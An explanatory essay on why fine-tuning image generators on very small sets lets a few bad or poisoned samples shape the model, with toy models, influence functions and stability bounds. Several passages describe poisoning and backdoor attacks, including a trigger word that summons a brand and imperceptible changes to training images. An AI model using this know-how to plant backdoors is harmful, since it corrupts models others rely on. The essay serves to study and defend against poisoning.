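# Why fine-tuning on very small data sets makes models sensitive to a few bad samples

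## Fine-tuning on a handful of images and the usual set sizes

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company or research group first trains a large model on hundreds of millions of examples or more, at great expense. Anyone with a copy of that model can then cheaply adapt it to a narrow job, such as drawing one particular person or answering in one firm's house style. For image models, the chosen examples, called the reference set, may number fewer than ten.

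One bad picture makes up a fifth of a five-picture training set but a negligible share of a set of 400 million. Matsumoto (2025), in *how spamming stylized images can poison the (gen AI) well*, states the common view that the examples in fine-tuning sets have a disproportionate effect on the model because the sets are small. This seems right, but how far it holds depends on what training does with each picture and how small the sets really are.

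### One bad photograph in five

Suppose someone wants an image generator to draw their own dog and collects five photographs. Four are fine, but the fifth shows either a neighbour's dog of the same breed or the right dog with a stock agency's watermark across the middle. The owner does not notice and starts training.

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The software takes a batch of one or more photographs from the set and measures the model's error on them. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error, and moves the weights a small distance in that direction. Each such move is a step, and one pass through all five photographs is an epoch. With one photograph per batch, an epoch takes five steps, so a run of 1,000 steps makes 200 epochs.

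The fifth photograph therefore supplies 200 of the 1,000 gradients, and the training loop treats it like the others. If it has a watermark, those gradients push the model towards watermarked pictures, but also towards the right dog. A photograph of the neighbour's dog is a worse fault, because it gives two different animals the same caption.

One of the owner's five photographs is bad, which is 20% of the set, and it gets 200 exposures, the number of times training processes it. The count of bad samples, their share of the set and their exposures need not change together. Adding 45 good photographs would leave the count at 1 but cut the share to 2%, and the exposures would then depend on how long the owner trains the model.

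A bad sample is any training example that teaches the model something unwanted. When the owner includes one, it is by accident. If somebody includes one on purpose, it is called a poisoned sample, though the purpose need not be hostile. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, propose that people add faint noise to their portraits before publishing them, so that a stranger who trains on the portraits gets a useless model. A backdoor is a narrower kind of unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, so tests that leave out the trigger don't reveal it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, built a backdoor in which the word "sportswear" in a prompt was meant to bring up a particular brand.

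Training computes the gradient in the same way whether a bad image was included deliberately or by accident. But an attacker can select or even optimise a poisoned image for the damage it does, whereas a stray watermark is not chosen for its effect on the model. Results from attack studies are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a dog owner who chooses training photos carelessly.

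### How a diffusion model learns from a photograph

The image generators in question are diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise. Le and colleagues set out the training procedure compactly. Take a training picture x, pick a noise level at random, and mix the picture with random noise ε:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a is close to 1 for a lightly noised picture and close to 0 for one that is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates ε. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared distance between the estimate and the true noise. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Many models, including the openly available Stable Diffusion, do all this on a compressed version of the picture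 and expand the result at the end.

Each exposure adds fresh noise, so the gradient varies across 200 exposures to the same photograph. Heavy noise leaves little but the rough layout, so the watermark hardly affects the loss. Under light noise, the network has to get the fine detail right, including the watermark. The loss does not account for whether a detail belongs to the subject, so reproducing the watermark lowers the error on the fifth photograph.

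### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) is designed for almost exactly the kind of project the owner has. It fine-tunes a text-to-image model on three to five casual photographs of one subject so that the model can draw that subject in new places and poses. Every photograph gets the same caption, "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word that serves as the subject's name.

An existing word such as "special" is a poor choice because it already has a meaning for the model, which training would first have to undo. A random string of characters is not much better, since the model may split it into single letters, which have their own associations. Ruiz and colleagues instead look for rare tokens (the fragments into which the model splits text) in the model's vocabulary. Le and colleagues use "sks", and a recent model card from mariosesan, *trained-flux2-klein-4b*, still has "a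 photo of sks dog" as its example prompt.

Many guides call this name a "trigger word", which invites confusion with backdoors. The user chose the name and knows what it does, but the two work in much the same way. DreamBooth ties a set of visual features to a rare word, and if a watermark is among those features, it can become tied to the word too. The user would then see the watermark in pictures of "[V] dog" and perhaps nowhere else.

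The class noun, "dog", matters as much as the name, because it lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, such as what one looks like from behind. When Ruiz and colleagues trained on five subjects with the correct noun, the generated pictures scored 0.744 on DINO, which uses a separate image network to measure likeness to the real subject (higher is better). The score was 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. A backpack captioned as a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. The wrong-noun runs had the wrong noun on every picture, so they do not measure the effect of a single mistake, but they do show that a good photograph with a bad caption can be a bad sample.

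DreamBooth's loss has two parts:

L = L_ref + λ · L_prior

L_ref is the noise-removal error on the reference photographs, with the caption "a [V] dog". L_prior is the same kind of error on ordinary pictures of the class, with the caption "a dog". The original model generates about 1,000 of these class pictures before fine-tuning starts, although Ruiz and colleagues note that fewer will do. The factor λ sets the weight of L_prior, and they use λ = 1. Their formula compares the network's output with the clean picture, while Le and colleagues compare it with the noise. This makes little difference, because either one can be computed from the other and the noisy picture.

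The second part is there to stop the first from narrowing the meaning of the general word. With the first part alone, after enough steps on one dog, the model draws that dog whenever a prompt mentions a dog. Ruiz and colleagues measured how closely pictures of random members of the class resembled the specific subject, using 15 subjects. The similarity was 0.664 without the second part and 0.493 with it. With the second part, pictures of the subject were slightly more varied (0.391 against 0.371 on a diversity measure) and slightly less faithful (0.684 against 0.712 on DINO).

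L_prior may also protect the owner a little from the fifth photograph. If the two parts of the loss produce gradients of similar size, the five reference photographs share about half of the training signal, so the bad one supplies about a tenth of the whole instead of a fifth. But the class pictures are captioned "a dog", so they help preserve the general meaning of that word and contain no information about what "[V] dog" should look like. The bad photograph is still one of only five examples of that. Ruiz and colleagues found that the model copied the surroundings in the photographs less when L_prior was on, and a watermark is arguably part of the surroundings. However, they used ordinary photographs of each subject, so this only suggests that L_prior might help with a watermark.

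The paper reports that large diffusion models, when set up carefully, learn a new subject from a few photographs without overfitting, which means reproducing the training pictures instead of making new ones. It also lists overfitting among the method's failures. If a prompt resembles the original setting, the output can be close to a training photograph, and models trained for too long tend to repeat the poses in the training set. Both observations can hold because much depends on the number of training steps, and about 1,000 were enough for good results.

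Ruiz and colleagues also varied the number of photographs from one to five for two subjects, a corgi and a backpack. The corgi's DINO score rose from 0.798 with one photograph to 0.876 with four, and the backpack's rose from 0.494 to 0.604. A fifth photograph improved neither score. Two subjects are weak evidence for an optimum, and the highest scores differ very little, but the result helps explain why such small sets became normal. A user who judges by the quality of the generated pictures has little reason to collect more photographs, even though a larger set would dilute the effect of a bad one.

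### LoRA

The original form of DreamBooth changes every layer of the model, so the user has to store a second full-sized model. LoRA avoids this, and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, describes LoRA as the most popular method for training them.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are big tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds a trainable change to it:

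W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W₀, so the change can reach every entry of W₀, but only in a restricted pattern. B starts out as all zeros, so the product is also zero and the model starts unchanged. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. On the language tasks they tried, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

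Training a whole d × k matrix means training d × k numbers, while LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k). GPT-3, the largest model in the paper, has square matrices that are 12,288 wide, with 150,994,944 numbers in each. At rank 4, LoRA trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers per matrix, or 1/1,536 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a more typical case, with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, where LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 1/256 as many.

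The user chooses the rank, and "low" is relative. Chen and colleagues train at rank 128, which would mean more than a million trained numbers for a matrix 4,096 wide.

The trained A and B matrices are saved in a small file called an adapter, which others can load onto their own copy of the base model. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 example, the file shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Black Forest Labs gives a typical size of 10 to 200 megabytes for FLUX models, and the seven adapters that Chen and colleagues took from the sharing site Civitai range from 18 to 144 megabytes. Files this small are easy to share, and people share them in large numbers, usually without the training images.

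DreamBooth specifies the pictures, the captions and the loss, while LoRA specifies which numbers may change. A user can combine them, as Le and colleagues do in one of their tests. With LoRA, the watermarked photograph still supplies one of the five gradients, but that gradient updates A and B instead of W₀. Whether restricting the update in this way makes a stray detail harder to learn is an empirical question.

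Textual Inversion, introduced by Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) in *An Image is Worth One Word*, trains even fewer parameters. It leaves the whole model frozen and trains only the numbers that represent one new word, also using three to five pictures.

### How many images people use

The research papers are mostly precise about set sizes. Ruiz and colleagues and Gal and colleagues both use three to five pictures. Le and colleagues, who train on faces, use four per person. Chen and colleagues built a set for each of the seven popular Civitai adapters they tried to imitate. In their appendix, they describe using 30 generated pictures per adapter plus all the showcase pictures from its public page, but in their account of the method they report fewer than 20 samples. They fixed the set at 50 for the rival methods in their comparison.

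Outside research, the figures come from training guides and from the occasional adapter whose maker has published its training data. StationThis' *ansemflux-klein*, an adapter for one character, comes with all 14 of its captioned training pictures and its training settings. RunComfy, a company that rents out computing for such training, recommends 20 to 60 pictures for a character in its *AI Toolkit LoRA Training Guides*. A user's guide to the training tool on Civitai says 10 to 100, preferably at least 30, and another guide on Civitai says a style may need at least 50 to 100. *How To Train Anima LoRAs*, a TechTactician blog guide for a different image model, says 20 to 50 are enough for most characters and styles.

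| Source | What the model learns | Images in the set | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruiz and colleagues | one object or pet | 3–5 | about 1,000 steps |
| Gal and colleagues | one object or style | 3–5 | 5,000 steps, batch of 4 on each of two processors |
| Le and colleagues | one person | 4 | 1,000 steps, batch of 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | imitations of seven Civitai adapters | 30 plus showcase pictures, or fewer than 20 | 500 steps, batch of 4 |
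| StationThis | one character | 14 | 4,000 steps |
| RunComfy | one character | 20–60 | |
| Civitai, guide to the trainer | one character | 10–100, preferably 30 or more | |
| Civitai, general guide | a style | at least 50–100 | |
| TechTactician | a character or style | 20–50 | |

The lower half of the table is less reliable than the upper half, because the guides offer rules of thumb and disagree by a factor of about two on styles. A style plausibly needs more pictures than a subject, since the set has to show the same style applied to many different things. But Gal and colleagues taught styles from three to five pictures, so a large set is not strictly required.

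Part of the spread may come from the software. The general guide on Civitai says that some older training programs accept extra pictures as a baseline, much like DreamBooth's class pictures, and it suggests 1,700 of them for 17 training pictures. The guide adds that Civitai's own trainer and the FLUX models do not support them and need larger training sets instead.

Matsumoto's essay also gives ranges, 3 to 20 images for DreamBooth and 50 to 300 for a LoRA style, with no source for either. The DreamBooth minimum matches the papers, but none of the DreamBooth experiments above uses more than five images, although 14 or 20 would be normal for a LoRA of a character. For styles, 50 is a fair reading of the Civitai guide but too high as a general minimum, and none of these documents recommends anything near 300. The essay is right about the order of magnitude, but if anything overstates how large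 the sets are.

The usual set sizes, a few to a few dozen images for a subject and a few dozen to about a hundred for a style, are what people recommend, and actual practice could vary more. A survey of adapter files might show how many images people upload. Chen and colleagues read the frequencies of caption tags from the metadata in LoRA files while testing a way to detect tampering. The count for the most frequent tag gives a rough minimum for the number of captioned images.

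The instructions do agree that every picture matters. Black Forest Labs tells users to remove pictures with artifacts or low quality. Adobe's *Best practices for training custom models*, a help page updated in September 2026, warns that a custom model learns from every image in the set. RunComfy advises against watermarks unless they are the adapter's subject, and also against near-duplicates: "Remove near-duplicates unless you intentionally want one shot to dominate." Near-duplicates give a flawed picture more influence. Two near-identical flawed pictures make up a third of a set of six, even if the owner thinks of them as one picture. None of this is experimental evidence, but it suggests that people who train adapters for a living have run into the problem.

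### How often training returns to each image

Set size is half of the calculation. The other half is the number of times that training goes back to each picture, which follows from three settings:

exposures per image = steps × batch size ÷ number of images

For Le and colleagues, this gives 1,000 × 2 ÷ 4 = 500, assuming that both images in each batch are reference photographs. If one is a class picture, the result is 250.

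Gal and colleagues show the model each picture far more often. They report a batch size of 4 on two processors, and they scale their learning rate by a factor of eight, from 0.005 to 0.04, which implies eight pictures per step. Over 5,000 steps that makes 40,000 exposures, or 8,000 for each picture in a set of five and over 13,000 in a set of three. These counts are more reasonable than they look because the method trains only a single word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

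The StationThis adapter was trained on each picture about 286 times, if the batch size was 1. Chen and colleagues are at the low end, with 2,000 exposures spread over 30 pictures, or about 67 each, and fewer once the showcase pictures are added. Current instructions give a similar range. Black Forest Labs suggests 1,500 to 3,000 steps for a character, which works out to between 25 and 150 exposures per picture with RunComfy's 20 to 60 pictures and one picture per step.

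The model that Gal and colleagues start from was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. In a single pass through that set, each picture is used once and makes up one part in 400 million of the training material. Real runs may make several passes, which increases each picture's exposures but not its share. In a run with Le and colleagues' settings, the owner's fifth photograph would be used 400 times and make up a fifth of the reference material. Compared with a picture in the single pass, it would have 400 times the exposures and 80 million times the share.

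A photograph's influence on the model does not scale directly with these factors. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, differs widely between recipes. Ruiz and colleagues use 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Stable Diffusion and Le and colleagues use a tenth of that, so 500 exposures under the second recipe may well move the model less than 200 under the first. The four-hundredth exposure to a photograph will also usually change the model less than the fourth, because the gradient from the photograph shrinks as the error on it does.

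By the same formula, the claim that small sets are fragile is ambiguous unless we know whether the experimenters held the number of steps or the number of epochs constant. In a run of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 2, one bad picture gets 500 exposures in a set of 4, 50 in a set of 40, and one in a set of 2,000. A larger set therefore reduces both the picture's share of the data and its exposures. But a user who moves to a larger set may well train for longer. If the number of epochs stays at 500, the bad picture gets 500 exposures whatever the size of the set, and only its share falls. If the number of exposures is what matters, a larger set trained for proportionally longer might offer much less protection than its size suggests.

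## Theory of how much one sample weighs in training

How far a bad sample moves the model depends on the other samples as well as on how many times training uses it. If the clean samples push the weights the opposite way, the bad sample's share of the set determines where the weights settle. A large set may give little protection when the clean samples don't push those weights at all, because the effect then depends on how many times the bad sample is used.

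### Each sample's weight in the average loss

Training minimises the average of the losses on the individual samples. For samples z₁ to zₙ and weights θ, that average is

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)]

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each sample contributes its own gradient multiplied by 1/n. Suppose k of the n samples are bad. Write g_clean for the mean gradient of the clean samples and g_bad for the mean gradient of the bad ones. A step over the whole set then moves the weights against

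(1 − k/n) · g_clean + (k/n) · g_bad

The factors are 0.8 and 0.2 with one bad photograph in five, and 0.9999 and 0.0001 with one in 10,000. Training in small batches follows the same expression on average.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) starts every sample with a weight of 1/n, so dropping a sample means changing its weight to 0. The importance of a sample is the difference between the model trained with its weight at 1/n and the model trained with its weight at 0.

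A model with a single weight θ shows how one sample's influence depends on the size of the data set. Let the loss on a sample with value x be ½(θ − x)², and let every clean sample have the value 0 and one bad sample the value 10. The θ that minimizes the average loss over all n samples is their mean, 10/n. This equals 2 for n = 5, 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.001 for n = 10,000.

At θ = 2, each of the four clean samples pulls θ down with a force of 2 and the bad sample pulls it up with a force of 8, so the forces cancel. Longer training does not change this balance. At a learning rate of 0.01, θ comes within 0.01% of 2 in 1,000 steps and stays there.

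If one in five training photographs has a watermark, an ideally trained diffusion model would put a full watermark on about a fifth of the pictures it generates, matching the share in the training set. It should not put a faint watermark on every picture, because a diffusion model does not generate the mean of its training pictures.

### Gradients of unequal size

The bad samples' term is the product of k/n and g_bad, and g_bad is often large. Under squared loss, a sample's gradient grows without limit as the sample gets farther from the current fit. If the bad value were 100 instead of 10, the optimum for n = 100 would be 1 instead of 0.1.

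Classifiers have a similar problem. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the gradient for logistic regression, a simple classifier, which contains a factor of one minus the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. This factor is 0.01 for a clean sample that the model gets right with 99% confidence, and 0.99 for a mislabelled sample whose false label gets a probability of 1%. In a set of 100 samples of the same kind, one such mislabelled sample can therefore balance the 99 clean ones and supply half of the total gradient magnitude.

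Barshan and colleagues found signs of this in an image classifier. For each of 10,000 test pictures, they estimated which five training pictures had helped the prediction most. These 50,000 picks included only 4,869 different training pictures. The classifier gave the labels of these pictures an average probability of 0.511, so it fitted many of them badly. They attribute this to the known tendency of outliers and mislabelled samples to have a high loss and therefore a strong influence.

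A short bad answer could weigh more in training than a long one, even though the average loss counts each of them once. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) choose training examples for language models by comparing gradients. They report that short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones, because an answer's gradient is averaged over its tokens.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested whether a model learns less from a visibly degraded picture. They trained a small network to recognise clothing, then fine-tuned it on a single picture of a handwritten digit, with or without random noise added. They report that the noise made no difference to how much the network relied on the sample, but the inequality they print beside that statement implies that it made some. The result is weak evidence because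 the paper is a preprint and this test used only a very small network.

Gradients also differ in direction. The gradient from a watermarked photograph of the right dog points mostly the same way as the gradients from clean photographs, and only the remainder does harm. Gradients disagree somewhat even in ordinary data. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated whether each sampled text moved a language model's weights towards their final values or away from them. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, around 0 to 1% of the texts moved the weights away for most of the first half of training, and about 8 to 10% did near the end. Those texts were not necessarily bad, so a gradient that points the wrong way is not a reliable sign of a bad sample.

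### Features that only the bad samples touch

In the first toy model, every clean sample counteracts the bad one, but none does in the next example, which is invented for illustration and has no published source. This example adds a second weight, w, which starts at 0 and does not affect the loss on clean samples. The loss on each of the k bad samples is ½(w − c)², so training on these samples moves w towards some value c.

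A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data would work roughly like this. The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the dog owner writes a separate caption for each photograph, and only the caption for the watermarked one contains the word "beach". The other photographs show that "[V] dog" does not imply a watermark, but they provide no evidence about "beach".

The average gradient on w is (k/n)(w − c), because the clean samples contribute zero. Each step at learning rate η therefore closes a fraction ηk/n of the remaining gap, and after T steps

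w = c · [1 − (1 − ηk/n)^T]

With η = 0.01, T = 1,000 and one bad sample, w gets about 86% of the way to c for n = 5, 9.5% for n = 100 and 0.1% for n = 10,000. The larger set appears to give about as much protection as in the first toy model, but this depends on giving all three runs the same number of steps. At one sample per step, 1,000 steps make 200 epochs for the set of five but only a tenth of an epoch for the set of 10,000, so training on the larger set will probably never reach the bad sample.

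If training instead makes one pass through the whole set, then T = n, and n almost cancels. With 250 bad samples, w moves about 92% of the way to c whether the set has 1,000 samples or 100,000. The cancellation is exact if the software takes the samples one at a time, because only the 250 steps with a bad sample move w. Each closes 1% of the remaining gap, so w covers 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, of the distance to c. This fits later experiments with language models, in which the number of poisoned texts mattered more than their share of the data.

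| Set size | Bad samples | Steps | Exposures of bad samples | Where θ settles (clean 0, bad 10) | How far w gets towards c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 86% |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 on average | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 100,000 | 250 | 0.025 | 92% |

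The fourth row should worry a careful user, because going from 5 photographs to 100 while keeping the number of epochs at 200 cuts the contested effect by a factor of 20 but does not reduce the uncontested effect.

Some experimenters hold the number of steps constant across data set sizes. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) compares ways of choosing training data for LoRA runs on sets of 1,024 to 8,192 samples. Every run has 1,024 batches of 16, so it uses each sample 16 times with the smallest set and twice with the largest. If one sample were bad, this kind of experiment could not separate the effect of its share of the data from the effect of how often it is used, because both would fall by a factor of eight from the smallest set to the largest.

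How far w moves also depends on batch size. In a batch of b samples, each gradient has a weight of 1/b, so the movement depends on the learning rate times the number of exposures, divided by b. Gal and colleagues raise the learning rate in proportion to the number of pictures per step, which cancels the division by b.

Most features of a real picture probably lie between θ and w, where clean data only weakly counteract a bad sample. Koh and Liang built a classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Their data covered about 20,000 patients, only 24 of them children. They removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had. The classifier trained on the remaining data misjudged many children in the test data. Koh and Liang then estimated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misjudged child, chosen at random. Each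 of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The four made up only 0.02% of the training set, but almost no other data in it were relevant to predictions about children.

### Influence functions

To measure a sample's influence directly, one would remove the sample, train again and compare the two models. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning, estimate the result without retraining. If θ̂ minimises the average loss, removing a sample z shifts the minimum by approximately

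(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here ∇ℓ is the sample's gradient at the minimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises in each direction from the minimum. The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum and that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point and no flat directions.

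H is large in directions where a change would raise the loss on many samples, so its inverse is small and so is the shift. In a direction that only k samples affect, H is of order k/n and its inverse is of order n/k. Multiplying by the 1/n in front leaves 1/k, which does not depend on the size of the data set. The four children among the 20,000 patients are roughly such a case.

Koh and Liang also showed that an attacker can exploit these directions. They took a pretrained image network and trained only its top layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. It classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for changes to training pictures, too small to see, that would flip the answer. Changing one training picture, 0.06% of the set, was enough for 57% of them. Changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. The attacks worked by pushing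 a training picture in a direction where the other pictures varied little, and ambiguous or mislabelled pictures made good starting points. However, each attack targeted one known test picture, and Koh and Liang expect attacks to get harder as the training set grows.

The formula is least accurate for very small sets. In the first toy model with n = 5, H is 1 and the bad sample's gradient at the minimum is 2 − 10 = −8. The estimated shift is −8/5 = −1.6, which is 20% too small, because removing the bad sample returns θ to 0, a true shift of −2. For n = 100 the error is 1%, and in this model it always equals the share of the set that the user removes. With two bad samples in five, the formula predicts a shift of −2.4 and the true one is −4. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the first-order estimate can be inaccurate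 when somebody removes a group of samples, because the weights may then move a long way. The same problem arises when somebody removes a single photograph from a set of five, since it makes up a fifth of the data. The paper adds a second-order correction, which brought the estimates closer to the true values for linear models.

The formula fails worse in the second toy model. If training runs until w reaches c, the bad sample's loss and gradient are both zero, so the formula gives the sample no influence on w. But without the sample, w would have stayed at 0. When training has fitted a small set almost perfectly, a low influence score may therefore mean only that the model has already learned the sample.

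Koh and Liang tested the method where its assumptions fail. They trained a small image network for 500,000 iterations without reaching a minimum, then compared the estimated effect of removing each of its 100 most influential training samples with the measured effect. The correlation was high, at 0.86. But they measured the effect by removing the sample and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing weights. This kind of check cannot detect the failure in the second toy model either, because w would stay at c after the removal.

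Another approach adds up a sample's effect during training. Xia and colleagues start from an earlier method of this type. Each time training uses sample z, the loss on some other sample z′ falls by approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, a number that is large and positive if they point the same way. Summed over N epochs, the influence is

η₁ · ⟨∇ℓ(z′, θ₁), ∇ℓ(z, θ₁)⟩ + … + η_N · ⟨∇ℓ(z′, θ_N), ∇ℓ(z, θ_N)⟩

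where θ₁ to θ_N are the weights after each epoch. The sum has one term per exposure and no requirement that training reach a minimum. In the second toy model it would credit the bad sample for moving w in the early epochs, even if the later terms are close to zero. For fine-tuning, which often stops well before any minimum, this seems the more natural measure.

### The stability bound

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves a limit on how much any single sample can affect the trained model, whereas the estimates above concern particular samples. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent, the plain form of training, with one randomly chosen sample per step.

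The proof compares two runs, with the same random choices, on two sets that differ in one sample. Both runs start from the same weights. At each step there is a chance of 1/n that they draw the sample that differs. If no gradient is larger than L, that step drives the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αL, where α is the learning rate at that step. At all other steps the runs use the same sample. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a shared step cannot increase the distance. Adding up the expected increases over T steps, and converting distance into loss, gives

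change in loss on any sample ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T)

The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates and shrinks as the training set grows. With a constant learning rate η, the sum is ηT, so the bound is 2L²ηT/n. How far one bad sample moves w in the second toy model also depends on ηT/n.

Hardt and colleagues get a different bound if the loss on every sample is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount γ in every direction. Each shared step then pulls the two runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), which does not depend on the number of steps. The first toy model meets this condition because the loss on every sample has a curvature of 1. In the second, the loss on the clean samples is flat in w, so nothing pulls the runs together and only the bound that grows with training applies.

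For k bad samples, swapping them for clean ones one at a time and adding the bounds multiplies the single-sample bound by k. In a single epoch at a constant learning rate η, the learning rates sum to ηn, so the total bound is 2L²kη, which again does not depend on the set size n.

These bounds are upper limits, so they can show that a large data set is safe but not that a small one is fragile. In the second toy model with c = 1, L is 1 and the loss on a bad sample is at most 0.5. At 1,000 steps and η = 0.01, the bound for n = 10,000 is 0.002, and the true change is about half of that. For n = 100, the bound is 0.2 and the true change is about 0.09. For n = 5, the bound is 4, which is eight times the largest possible loss, so it gives no information about the true change, which is 0.49.

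Neural networks are not convex. Hardt and colleagues have a third bound for that case, which requires losses between 0 and 1 and a learning rate that falls at least as fast as c/t, for a constant c and step number t. Leaving out constant factors, it is

T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

where β limits how quickly the gradient can change. The proof relies on the fact that in a large set the differing sample usually turns up late, after the learning rate has fallen. In a set of five, training reaches it within the first five steps if the software goes through the set in order, while the learning rate is still near its highest. Once again the theory's protection is missing where fine-tuning would need it.

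### Adam, clipping and class pictures

All three bounds are for plain gradient descent. Xia and colleagues note that people usually train language models on instructions with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. In simplified form, the update is

−η · m / √(v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant. Nishida and colleagues avoid Adam in their formula for a single text's influence and use plain gradient descent instead. Under Adam, as Nishida and colleagues explain, the effect of a sample also depends on what earlier batches left in the running averages.

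For the weight w in the second toy model, Adam can largely undo the protection of a large data set. If every step uses the whole set, the gradient on w, m and the square root of v all contain the factor k/n. The factor cancels in Adam's update, so w moves by about η per step whatever the size of the set. If each step uses one sample, a rough calculation gives an average movement proportional to the square root of k/n. Going from 5 samples to 100 then slows w by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 20 under plain gradient descent. This assumes that clean samples have no gradient on w. In a real network they have a small gradient on nearly every weight, which keeps v larger and restores some of the dilution.

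Clipping, by contrast, can reduce a sample's weight by capping the size of a gradient. Hardt and colleagues note that it lowers L and therefore all their bounds. If the software takes one sample at a time and caps each gradient at 1, the outlier in the first toy model with n = 5 pulls with a force of at most 1 instead of 8, and the balance moves from 2 to 0.25. But if each batch contains the whole set and the software clips only the total gradient, the balance stays at 2, because the total gradient there is already zero. Clipping is therefore most useful against an outlier when the batches are small.

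DreamBooth's class pictures reduce a bad photograph's effect only where they conflict with it. Suppose the class pictures in the first toy model also have the value 0, and their loss counts as much as that of the five reference samples. The optimum falls from 2 to 1. The weight w is unaffected, because DreamBooth adds the class loss without shrinking the reference loss, and the class pictures contribute nothing to the gradient on w. So although class pictures are estimated to cut a bad photograph's share of training from a fifth to a tenth, its effect does not always shrink with its share. The model could learn a quirk tied to the subject's rare name almost as strongly as it would without class pictures.

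### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned samples any training method for classification can tolerate. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient method needs n clean samples to classify a given input correctly, then any method can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N samples, counting the poisoned ones.

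If N/n of a data set's N samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain one poisoned sample on average. At most about 37% of such draws are entirely clean, so a learner that needs at least n clean samples to learn the task cannot count on getting them.

In the formal statement, n is the size of the smallest clean training set with which some learner can classify a given input correctly with a required probability. The claim is that, for any learner and any training set size N, an attacker can reduce this probability to that of a blind guess or lower with, on average, on the order of N/n insertions and removals. The attacker knows the true distribution of the data and can remove clean samples as well as add poisoned ones, which is much more than most real attackers can do.

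Wang and colleagues prove the claim in three settings, each with its own restriction on which learners count:

- The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k clean samples, and poisoning a fraction of about 1/k defeats it.
- There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of m samples, and a fraction of about 1/m is enough to defeat it.
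- The inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown centre. The more the relevant classes overlap, the more clean samples the learner needs and the smaller the fraction that defeats it.

It is a conjecture for all other tasks. The paper supports it with a more general argument about telling two distributions apart, but the argument does not prove the conjecture for neural networks, let alone image generators.

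The memorisation case shows how the conjecture fits with the toy models. If N samples cover m inputs evenly, each input occurs about N/m times, so the lethal dose for an input is about the number of clean samples that contain it. An attacker has to outweigh only those samples. For an input that hardly ever appears in clean data, such as a rare trigger, that number could be close to zero even in an enormous set.

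There is also evidence that a defence can get near the limit. Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method, splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it. If each model needs n samples, a training set of N samples has room for N/n models, so the number of poisoned samples that the vote can withstand is also of the order of N/n. To reduce the amount of data each model needed, Wang and colleagues also trained the models on randomly altered copies of the pictures. The number of poisoned samples that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

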